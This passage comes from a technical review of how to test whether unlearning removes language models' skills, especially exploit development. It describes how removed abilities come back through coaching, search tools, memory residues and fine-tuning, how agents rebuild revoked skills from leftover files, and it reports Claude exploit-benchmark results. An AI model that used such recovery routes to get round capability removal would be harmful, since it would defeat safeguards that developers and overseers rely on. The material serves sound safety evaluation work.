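| No added help | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Fact sheet on common flaws | 46 | 21 | 20 |
| Written plan for each task | 45 | 24 | 5 |
| Ready-made attack tool | 71 | 66 | 67 |

The fact sheet raises the changed model from 2 tasks to 21, but it raises the reference model by just as much, so the gain is not evidence of recovery. The attack tool completes most of the task for all three models, so we can learn very little about any of them from that row. The plan helps the changed model far more than the reference model, and the gap of 19 points is about four standard errors, too large to be luck. The changed model can probably still do some exploit-specific steps and has mainly lost the ability to put them in order. Testing only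 without help, or only with the fact sheet, would not have shown this.

The one-point gap with the fact sheet doesn't prove that nothing remains. Its standard error is about 5.7 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as ten points. As with component tests, the evaluator must choose a margin in advance and run enough tasks to support it.

The comparison also assumes that both models are equally good at using the scaffold. If the reference model has had less practice with tools, it may fail for that reason, and the changed model's success will look like leftover skill. Testing both models on harmless tasks in the same scaffold can check for this. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that when a test retrains or compresses the changed model, the reference model be retrained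 or compressed in the same way.

The results of coaching are hard to interpret without a reference model that never learned the material. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model taught an unlearned model through several rounds of dialogue, and the unlearned model regained some, but not all, of its lost performance. The study takes this as evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. But good teaching also helps a model that never knew the material, so the result needs a comparison with a reference model given the same coaching. Large reference models are rare, though *Deep Ignorance* (2025) produced some by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data.

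### When the model can search

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, come close to a same-scaffold test. They gave the original model and several unlearned versions the same agent software, with tools such as web search, and asked them about famous people (the RWKU benchmark) and the Harry Potter books. These are the scores on the forgotten material for the original and a version unlearned with NPO. A higher score means more of the correct answer appeared.

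| Test and model | Original, alone → with tools | Unlearned, alone → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 → 74.6 | 44.6 → 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 → 43.3 | 9.7 → 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 → 34.9 | 10.0 → 32.9 |

Tools closed at least half the gap between the two models in every row. For the larger model, the gap shrank from 7.7 points to 2.0, so unlearning made little difference to someone who used that model with a search engine.

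The comparison didn't include a model that had never learned the material, so these results can't show whether the unlearned models had kept any of it. The original model's scores also rose with tools, so the tools were clearly supplying answers. A model never trained on Harry Potter might do just as well with the same search results, in which case the recovery wouldn't show how thoroughly NPO had worked.

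Chen and colleagues then trained the unlearned models not to search for the forgotten answers. In simulated runs, a model received a reward of 1 for a safe refusal and −2 for revealing the forgotten answer, with smaller penalties for searching for it. This lowered the NPO model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5 on famous people. Its score on related people it was supposed to remember also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The training changes how a model uses a search tool but doesn't remove its ability to read the results, so developers who use this method are relying on suppression.

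Adding tools can also make forgetting look better than it is. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, gave six unlearned models a search tool over a fixed set of web pages about the authors in TOFU. The average score fell from 29.7 to 12.9 on the authors the models should have forgotten, but also from 34.9 to 17.3 on the authors they should have remembered. The versions of Qwen3-8B gave no answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions. An evaluator who looked only at the forget test would have mistaken a failure of the scaffold for successful unlearning.

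### When the system has a memory

Lin and colleagues also gave the six models a store of saved records, which raised the forget score for five of them. The score rose most for a version of Qwen3-8B, from 16.8 to 30.1. They conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the parameters.

That conclusion is doubtful, because they also say, in describing the set-up, that the store held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, it couldn't have supplied the answers. Records about other authors may have shown the model how such answers are usually worded, which could raise the score because it counts words shared with the correct answer. Memory also raised the average score on remembered authors from 34.9 to 56.8, which fits this explanation. Testing the same memory with the original model and with a model trained without the forgotten authors would help to settle the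 matter, but the main results include neither test.

In other systems, the memory holds the skill itself. Agent developers often use "skill" to mean stored instructions that an agent loads for a task. *EVISKILL* (2026) describes these as reusable guidance that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An operator can revoke such a skill by deleting its entry from a list. *OBLIVION* tests whether the agent can then rebuild it from information the deletion left behind.

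Its benchmark has 160 cases, 88 of them attacks. In each attack case, traces of the revoked skill remain in places such as saved memories, archived files, descriptions of tools or transcripts of earlier tasks. The agent can use only basic tools, such as those for reading and writing files. An attack counts as successful if the agent turns these traces into something lasting or usable, such as a helper program or a new entry in the list of tools, but not if it only reads or talks about the old skill.

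With no defence, all 88 attacks succeeded. Fixed rules about where information from the revoked skill may go reduced this to 66. The full defence reduced it to 10 (11.4%). It is designed to delete leftovers from six kinds of storage and track whatever remains, so it can intervene before the agent makes the skill permanent or callable. All 64 ordinary tasks still worked. Of 128 harder cases, in which harmless work resembled rebuilding a skill, 74.2% passed, compared with 84.4% without a defence.

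The 100% success rate mainly confirms that each benchmark case was built with enough material to rebuild the skill. It doesn't show how often an agent would do so in a real workplace. The registrations, outside actions and program runs were simulated, and in the tests with a live model, fixed programs scored its responses afterwards. It is unclear why the full defence works so much better than the fixed rules. Both blocked an action in 13 of the 160 cases (8.1%), yet 78 attacks failed under the full defence. In many other cases, the full defence only recorded a warning and let the action go ahead. The clean-up may explain much of the difference, but the main results don't measure its effect separately.

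*OBLIVION* also lacks a control that would separate the effect of the leftover files from that of the model's general abilities. Deleting a skill from a list doesn't change the model, so the natural control is the same model in a workspace that never contained the skill. If it writes an equivalent helper program from scratch, cleaning up the files could never have been enough, whereas if it fails, the model in the original test depended on the leftover files.

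Other agent studies that Xu and colleagues review show how unlearning can succeed in one part of a system and fail in another:

- ToolDelete changes a model's parameters so that it loses the ability to use chosen tools. On a 7-billion-parameter model, performance with the deleted tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the others hardly changed (73.1 to 73.3). The tests didn't cover files or messages that earlier uses of those tools had left behind.
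- An audit of agent memory planted distinctive made-up strings in 50 conversation histories. Deleting the original records but keeping their summaries left a leakage score of 0.20 on Gemma 3 12B. Rewriting the summaries lowered this to 0.11, and deleting everything lowered it to zero.
- A medical system removed items from its memory and also changed the model's parameters. Searches of the memory then found none of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.

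The 73% could come from knowledge left in the parameters, or the model could be inferring the answers from its other medical knowledge. Testing a model that had never seen those items would show how much of the score general knowledge can explain.

### Is it a failure if the model needs help?

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has failed if the model succeeds only when the knowledge is supplied. Shumailov and colleagues think it has, at least when the purpose of unlearning is to prevent a use, because the model does what the developer said it couldn't do. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of restricted content, because an answer that cites its source still reveals the content. They don't claim that every sourced answer is a failure of unlearning.

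Peng and colleagues want the opposite for harmless but protected material, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a person's own records. They argue that a model should still be able to use this material when the user provides it. The strict definition of unlearning supports them, since a model retrained without the chapter could still summarise it if somebody pasted it in.

The disagreement is partly about what unlearning is for. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data but with data about many similar people. When a user gives it the person's address and other details, it infers something private about their health. The retraining worked as intended, and the harm came from combining general patterns with the user's information. They argue that no change to a model's parameters can guarantee what it will produce from a new prompt, let alone what people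 will do with the answer.

Removing a skill may still offer protection if the model needs help to recover it, because somebody has to provide that help. A person who could write a good plan for an exploit may already be able to develop the exploit, so the model adds less for them than it would for a novice. How long this protection lasts depends on the kind of help. Once an expert has written a general fact sheet, anybody can copy it into a prompt, but a plan for attacking one program is no use against another, so somebody has to write a new plan each time.

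Evaluators can therefore report the changed model's own score with each kind of help, as well as the comparison with the reference model. In the invented example, the fact sheet gives no evidence against removal, but the changed model solves 21 of 100 tasks with it. To judge that risk, the evaluator would also need to know how long the sheet took to write and whether someone without security training could find or assemble one like it.

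Making the model unable to use supplied knowledge is rarely practical when the skill to be removed is exploit development. The RMU models broke down when they read the facts about invented authors, and a model that did the same when it read a report of a security flaw couldn't help repair the program.

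## What do further training and internal probes reveal?

Coaching, tools and longer reasoning don't change a model's parameters. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters can also train the model further, which often restores abilities that prompting doesn't. A relearning test measures how much further training it takes to restore a removed skill. Evaluators can also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect information in the model's internal activations.

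### Training on some facts and testing on others

If a model can state the facts it was supposed to lose after an evaluator trains it on them, the training may have taught it those facts again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on the others.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's parameters and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

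I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training data had said so, a model that had truly lost the fact would have ended up with the same parameters, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it as follows:

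- Choose facts that are no help in guessing one another, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
- Make the model unlearn both groups.
- Train the unlearned model on T.
- Test it on V.

They tried this on Llama 3 8B with the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a filtered version of WMDP and a list of invented people's birthdays. In each case, T had 628 multiple-choice questions and V had 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They calculated

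recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

Among versions of the model that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When RMU was aggressive enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, training on T still brought back many of the dates.

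This points to hidden knowledge because T contains almost nothing that could teach the model V. Deeb and Roger checked this by training a model that had never seen the birthdays on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The recovery probably happened because unlearning had taught the model to withhold such facts in general, and training on T reversed this for V too. The test even worked on a model they had trained to withhold some birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays rose from 35% to 83% after training on T. The test might still miss facts that a method has hidden separately, each in its own part of the model.

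The 88% figure needs adjusting because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean the model had regained about 83% of its advantage over guessing. Training on T may also teach test-taking shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. If the same shortcut worked on the filtered version, it would give a recovery rate of 58% by itself. That would account for much of the 88% but not all of it, and the shortcut can't explain the event dates at all, since the options there are all years.

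The result was different for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, its recovery rate was below 35%, roughly what a model that had never seen the birthdays would reach, though the rate was still high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments on TOFU also add facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

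### Why a composite skill needs a reference curve

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide a capability into parts where training on one doesn't help with the others. Training a model on twenty exploits, for example, should help it write a twenty-first, because skills carry over to new cases. The definition of removal also doesn't work for skills, because it requires comparing the parameters with an alternative answer that could have been true, such as the World Health Organization having begun in 1949. There is no such alternative for 23 × 14, which can only equal 322.

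An evaluator can instead compare how quickly the changed model and the reference model learn. Write R(model, n) for the score on new composite tasks after training on n examples. The evidence of leftover skill is the gap

R(changed model, n) − R(reference model, n)

The figures below are invented.

| New exploit tasks solved (of 100) | No training | 50 examples | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
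| Changed model A | 2 | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Changed model B | 2 | 9 | 27 | 40 |
| Reference model | 2 | 8 | 28 | 40 |

Model A gets further with 50 examples than the reference model does with 500, so it had kept much of the skill. Model B also learns fairly fast, but no faster than a model that never had the skill, so its results are consistent with removal.

Each model also needs the training settings that suit it best, because otherwise a method that only slows training under one setting could be mistaken for removal. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over settings, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by training the original model.

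A model that never had a skill might learn it quickly because it already has the component abilities. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2026) studied this with functions that transform strings. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. A model that knows both can turn "cab" into "bac", and "bac" into "bbaacc", but it may not be able to turn "cab" into "bbaacc" in one problem. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful responses more likely. Models that already knew the separate functions learned to carry out combinations they had never seen, including combinations of more than two functions.

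The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task without any reinforcement learning on that task's combinations, as long as the model already had the basic skills for it. Practice at combining skills in harmless software projects might therefore help a model combine them to develop exploits. The string functions are a very simple setting, so the effect could be much weaker in exploit development. An evaluator can test for it by including harmless multi-step projects among the training examples.

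Neither result appeared when Yuan et al. trained the models to predict the next word on the same data. A relearning test that only trains the model to imitate worked examples could therefore miss a skill the model would learn by trial and error. Running an exploit usually shows whether it works, so a program could often supply the reward for trial-and-error training.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, provide figures from a related experiment. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented biographies, then asked questions that required it to combine facts it had memorised with new facts in the prompt. These are its scores after ordinary supervised training, in percent:

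| Trained on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

The model trained on the component abilities couldn't combine them reliably, but it improved greatly once reinforcement learning rewarded correct combinations. The model that had already trained on the combined task gained little from the same reinforcement learning. The improvement carried over to all three kinds of question only when a model had both component abilities. This is a problem for a developer who promises to keep every component, because keeping them may also let reinforcement learning teach the model the combined skill.

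In the second row, the model scored 90.3% on familiar chains, which alone would suggest that supervised training had taught the skill, but it mostly failed when a relation was new. A model can also score well on a relearning test by memorising patterns if the training and test tasks are too similar. The test tasks therefore need to differ from the training examples in the kind of reasoning they require as well as in their details.

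Having the component skills isn't always enough for a model to learn to combine them, however. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five algebra problems. Models whose earlier training included some two-part chains improved substantially. Models that could solve the separate problems but had not been trained on any chains didn't improve at all. The study describes this result as in tension with Yuan et al.'s findings and suggests that models may first need some practice at combining skills.

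A large commercial model has presumably had plenty of such practice in ordinary programming, so it may behave more like the models that improved. But the results conflict, so it is unsafe to guess how fast a reference model would learn. The choice of training tasks also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising only the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. A relearning test that trains only on programming and debugging exercises could therefore miss a skill that a few complete tasks would bring back.

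### Models that never read the material

The reference models in *Deep Ignorance* are examples of slow relearning. The study trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter of its two filters removed the 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training that contained at least two terms from a list. Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

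The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered subject. In the study's comparison, models with safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. The main safeguard it compared was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces.

In the most informative comparison, the study trained the circuit-broken and filtered models in the same way on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions hardly changed. If the articles had taught the missing biology, the filtered models should have learned it too, so the circuit-broken models must already have had most of that knowledge.

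Information can be supplied in the prompt as well as through training. The study also tested the models on 1,000 new questions about research abstracts, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood further training and the abstract together. The filtered models' success with the abstract is what Shumailov and colleagues' argument predicts.

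It is unclear how far this resistance extends. According to the study, 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands, and the shortage of good training material is likely to be a bigger obstacle. The models were also fairly weak, scoring only about 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions before filtering, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to complete a task.

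Filtering may also work less well for exploit development. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Some knowledge of exploit development is like this, but much of the rest comes from ordinary programs, which may be why Reflection AI's Beam could still solve many exploit tasks after filtering. A filtered model is the right reference for measuring leftover skill, but it may learn exploit development much faster than the models in *Deep Ignorance* learned biology.

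### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Filtering and retraining is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to get similar resistance. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next word. The training reduces

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

where p is the teacher's probability for word x and q is the student's. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

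In their arithmetic experiment, the oracle described earlier had never been trained on multiplication or division. They trained two students to imitate it, one starting from the original model, which could do all four operations, and the other from random parameters. After training, both students gave almost the same answers as the oracle, including on multiplication and division, so it would have been hard to tell the three models apart by their answers.

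They then trained all three on multiplication and division for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and took the fastest recovery at each point. The original model learned the missing operations much sooner than the oracle did, while the student that had started from random parameters learned them at about the oracle's pace. All three could already add and subtract, so those abilities can't explain the difference. The original model had kept something about multiplication in its parameters, even though it behaved like a model that had never learned it. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't rule this out, however many questions they ask.

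In practice, a developer won't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had unlearned multiplication and division by ordinary methods. The unlearned models quickly relearned both operations. New networks distilled from them relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The benefit was smaller with RMU, which had damaged addition and subtraction and left a little more multiplication in place. The method also worked for removing Korean while keeping English.

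The students kept addition and subtraction and did not quickly relearn multiplication, which is some of the best available evidence on removing a composite skill. But they were retrained by imitating worked examples, and the experiments of Yuan et al. suggest that reinforcement learning might be faster. Exploit development also depends on far more components than multiplication does, so the result may not apply to it.

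Training a new network costs nearly as much as starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it and then repairs it by distillation. It changes the parameters θ to

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α made relearning slower but required more repair. On arithmetic, the method made a meaningful difference only once α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

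The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues think more repair training would help, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training did.

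Another idea is to teach a model false information so that it has trouble learning the truth later. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by adding inaccurate biology documents to the training data. The documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions and gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. The paper suggests that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

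### What a probe can find

Relearning shows that something survived in a model, but not what it was. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's internal activations before and after unlearning to measure how much information both versions contain. They let Y record whether a question belongs to the material the model should forget, and let B and U be the activations of the original and unlearned models. Then

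I(Y; B) = unlearned information + residual information

The unlearned information is the information about Y found only in the original model's activations, while the residual information is found in both models' activations. The residual information is estimated by training a simple classifier on each model's activations and requiring the two classifiers to agree.

These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and are measured in bits. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

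| Method | Unlearned | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the material | – | 0.002 |

Every unlearned model had far more residual information than the retrained one, but at least some of the estimates must be inaccurate. The two columns should add up to the same total for every method, because I(Y; B) depends only on the original model, yet the totals range from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. The calculation also gives only a lower bound on the residual information, so a high value is a reason to doubt removal, but a value near zero doesn't prove it.

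Residual information may help explain why relearning succeeds. Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, between residual information and the success of an attack that fine-tunes an unlearned model on a few harmless examples. The correlations were lower, at 0.39 to 0.51, for a standard test of whether a model saw particular data in training. Harmless examples are unlikely to teach the forgotten facts, so a natural interpretation is that the training restores access to information the model had kept. But these correlations leave half or more of the variation unexplained, and they don't show that the residual information caused the recovery.

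The RMU results show that a probe can mislead when used alone. RMU had the least residual information of any unlearning method in the table, yet Deeb and Roger recovered far more of the invented birthdays after RMU than after gradient ascent. The two studies used different facts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But RMU scrambles activations, which could easily hide information from a classifier that reads them while leaving that information in the parameters.

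Even when a probe finds information, the model may be unable to use it. Goel and colleagues measured whether activations reveal that a question belongs to the forgotten set, not whether they reveal its answer. In the random-answer experiments of Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, a classifier could identify the correct answers even though the model was guessing. A probe's success is even weaker evidence that the model can carry out a procedure. A probe might recover both numbers and the multiplication sign from the activations for "23 × 14", but the model would still have to do the calculation.

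Some of the information that a probe finds should remain after a successful removal. A model that reviews code needs to represent whether a line is unsafe, and a probe could probably find that in a reference model that has never seen an exploit. Evaluators therefore need to run the same probe on both models and treat only the additional information in the model under test as a possible trace of the removed skill.

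### When the answer becomes more likely but the reasoning gets worse

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, found another case in which a model seemed to know more than it could use. They tried to remove a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ability to solve problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability, while keeping the rest of its mathematics. One version of the method changed all the parameters, while the other changed only selected parts of the attention layers, which control how the model uses earlier words. These are the numbers of problems solved:

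| Problems | Base model | After supervised and reinforcement training | Selective unlearning | Full unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics to forget (of 150) | 34 | 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Other topics (of 200) | 58 | 77 | 76 | 56 |
| School word problems (of 256) | 124 | 188 | 190 | 172 |

Selective unlearning did little damage to other abilities, but it also removed little of the target skill, and the model still solved more of the target problems than the base model had. Full unlearning removed much more of the target skill, along with many of the other abilities.

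Zhou and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct worked solution and the correct final answer. After selective unlearning, the average token probability fell by about 1% in the solution and rose by 8% in the answer. After full unlearning, it fell by 13% in the solution and rose to more than two and a half times its original value in the answer, even though the model solved only half as many of these problems as before. On all eight problems that the selectively unlearned model newly got wrong, the solution had become less likely but the answer had not.

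The model had become worse at producing the chain of steps that leads to the answer, which it has to do to solve the problem. An evaluator who looked only at the answer's likelihood would have missed this and concluded that the model had forgotten nothing. A general tendency to favour short numerical answers might also explain the rise in likelihood. Checking whether wrong answers had become more likely too would help to settle this.

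Zhou and colleagues didn't test relearning, so it isn't clear whether the model lost the missing steps or only stopped producing them. A suitable test would train the unlearned model and the base model on a few of the target problems, then compare their full solutions to new problems of the same kind. A better reference than the base model would be a model given the same later training without the target topics, because the base model also lacks the training that improved other areas of mathematics.

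## What happened when a developer held back cyber skills but kept coding?

Unlearning researchers have mostly worked with small models. The closest large-scale case is a series of commercial releases from 2026, in which Anthropic improved the coding of its Claude Opus models and said it had held back on cyber skills in some way for two of them. Anthropic did not claim unlearning in either case, and its two statements describe different things.

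When it released Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. "Differentially" presumably means lowering them relative to the model's other abilities. The announcement doesn't give a method or a measured effect, so the efforts could have been unlearning, filtered data or something else, and they may have had little effect. Press accounts stated the claim more firmly. gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* reports that the company confirmed it had deliberately constrained these capabilities, and Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, writes of new techniques.

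In its July statement about Opus 5, Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. The company left out one way of teaching the skill rather than removing the skill afterwards. The model still learned from public web pages, which include plenty of writing about security, and from text generated by other models. Reflection AI went further with Beam by keeping exploit collections and malware out of the training data, a step Anthropic doesn't claim to have taken for Opus 5.

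Opus 4.8 came out in May, between the two. In the cyber chapter of its system card, the document that accompanies a release, Anthropic does not mention trying to reduce cyber skills or deciding to avoid training on them.

### Did the reduction in Opus 4.7 work?

Opus 4.7 was good at programming. According to gentic.news, it solved 87.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% of SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real software problems, and beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic also reports a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

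Opus 4.7's cyber skills seem to have stayed about the same. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the model's system card as showing cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives Opus 4.7's average pass rate on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level security tasks as 48.6%. The rate was 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its cyber skills.

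If the reduction worked, one would expect coding to improve while cyber scores stayed flat, even though better programming should usually help with exploits too. But the same pattern could appear without any reduction, for example if the new training taught the model to handle large software projects but little that is useful for exploits. Telling these explanations apart would require a second Opus 4.7, trained in the same way but without the attempt to reduce cyber skills, and Anthropic has published no results for such a model.

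The next release, Opus 4.8, came six weeks later, and its results are ambiguous. With safeguards off, it produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials on a Firefox test, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7. On ExploitBench, which grades progress towards an exploit from 0 to 16, the average score rose from 3.66 to 5.45. On a third test, OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 on none, though Anthropic calls the two models roughly equal on that test. If Anthropic dropped the experiment for Opus 4.8, the first two results might show the skill returning, but ordinary progress could explain them just as well.

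### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The evidence on Opus 5 is much fuller. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, whose system card Anthropic had published in June, on five tests:

- **OSS-Fuzz** gives the model a way to feed input into a fully patched open-source program. The model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for making the program crash by corrupting its memory, and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.
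- **Firefox 147** supplies crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser. The model has to choose one and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret. Partial control earns 0.5.
- **ExploitBench** supplies a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it. The model collects a flag for each of 16 capabilities that lead from a crash to a complete exploit.
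- **CyScenarioBench** requires a whole operation over many stages. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.
- **ExploitGym** supplies 869 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and counts the exploits that succeed by using the given flaw.

All the results below are with Anthropic's safeguards switched off.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
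| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | About 830 targets; limit not stated |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full marks | 0 | 4 | 13 | As above |
| Firefox 147: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 250 trials, five for each of 50 crash types |
| Firefox 147: full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | As above |
| ExploitBench: average flags (of 16) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | Five trials per flaw, up to 300 turns and 12 hours |
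| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | Two set-ups, 410 trials in all |
| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Nine challenges; limit not stated |
| ExploitGym: exploits of the given flaw | Well behind Opus 5 | Approaching Mythos 5 at two hours | Ahead of Opus 5 at two hours | Two hours or six hours |

The ExploitGym row has no numbers because Anthropic gives the counts only in a chart. Those counts may also be inaccurate, because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. A model that judges badly could raise or lower its own score.

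Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not as good at exploiting them. The best evidence that it finds flaws almost as well is OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find the flaw itself. Anthropic interprets the Firefox test the same way, but that evidence is weaker because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes. A model that scores 0.5 on that test has started to exploit a flaw, not discovered one.

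The Firefox test does show where the models stop. Of the trials that reached at least partial control, Opus 4.7 turned 3% into full exploits, Opus 4.8 13%, Opus 5 60% and Mythos 5 98%. Opus 5 reached that point in nearly as many trials as Mythos 5 (218 against 225) but completed 90 fewer exploits. The difference is far too large to be luck if the trials are independent. They may not be, because each model could choose which crash to develop, so many of its exploits may use the same few flaws.

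The other tests separate Opus 5 and Mythos 5 less clearly. On OSS-Fuzz, the models produced four and 13 full exploits, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 20 if they were equally good. On CyScenarioBench, each challenge is worth 11 points, so the 13-point gap is little more than one challenge.

The match in finding flaws may also be partly a ceiling effect. Mythos 5 scored on 80% of OSS-Fuzz targets and the older Mythos Preview on 76.7%, so the remaining targets may be too hard for any of these models within the limits of the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in exploit development.

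### A skill that grew without targeted training

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every test in the table, and it improved much more on exploits than on earlier steps. On ExploitBench, it averaged 1.8 times as many flags as Opus 4.8 and produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, much of the composite skill grew as a by-product of better general abilities.

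Small gains in reliability multiply across steps, just as the small losses described earlier do. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete exploit takes 20 independent, equally hard steps. Opus 4.8 completed an exploit in 0.5% of its ExploitBench trials, which corresponds to about 77% success at each step (0.77²⁰ ≈ 0.005). Opus 5 completed one in 24% of trials, or about 93% per step. A moderate gain in reliability is therefore enough to produce about 50 times as many exploits, even if the model learned no new attack techniques.

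A model with no deliberate training in security tasks wrote a working exploit for Firefox without some of its normal protections in more than half its attempts. Barez and colleagues would predict this result for a model that keeps its component abilities, although they were writing about skills that unlearning had removed. The result is evidence against relying on leaving out cyber training to keep a model from gaining cyber skills.

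Coding scores rose over the same period. Cyber Security News reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. On CursorBench, it nearly matched Fable 5 at about half the cost. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the gains over Opus 4.8 were largest in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, and rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability.

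| | Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 against Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Much better | Comparable on many tests |
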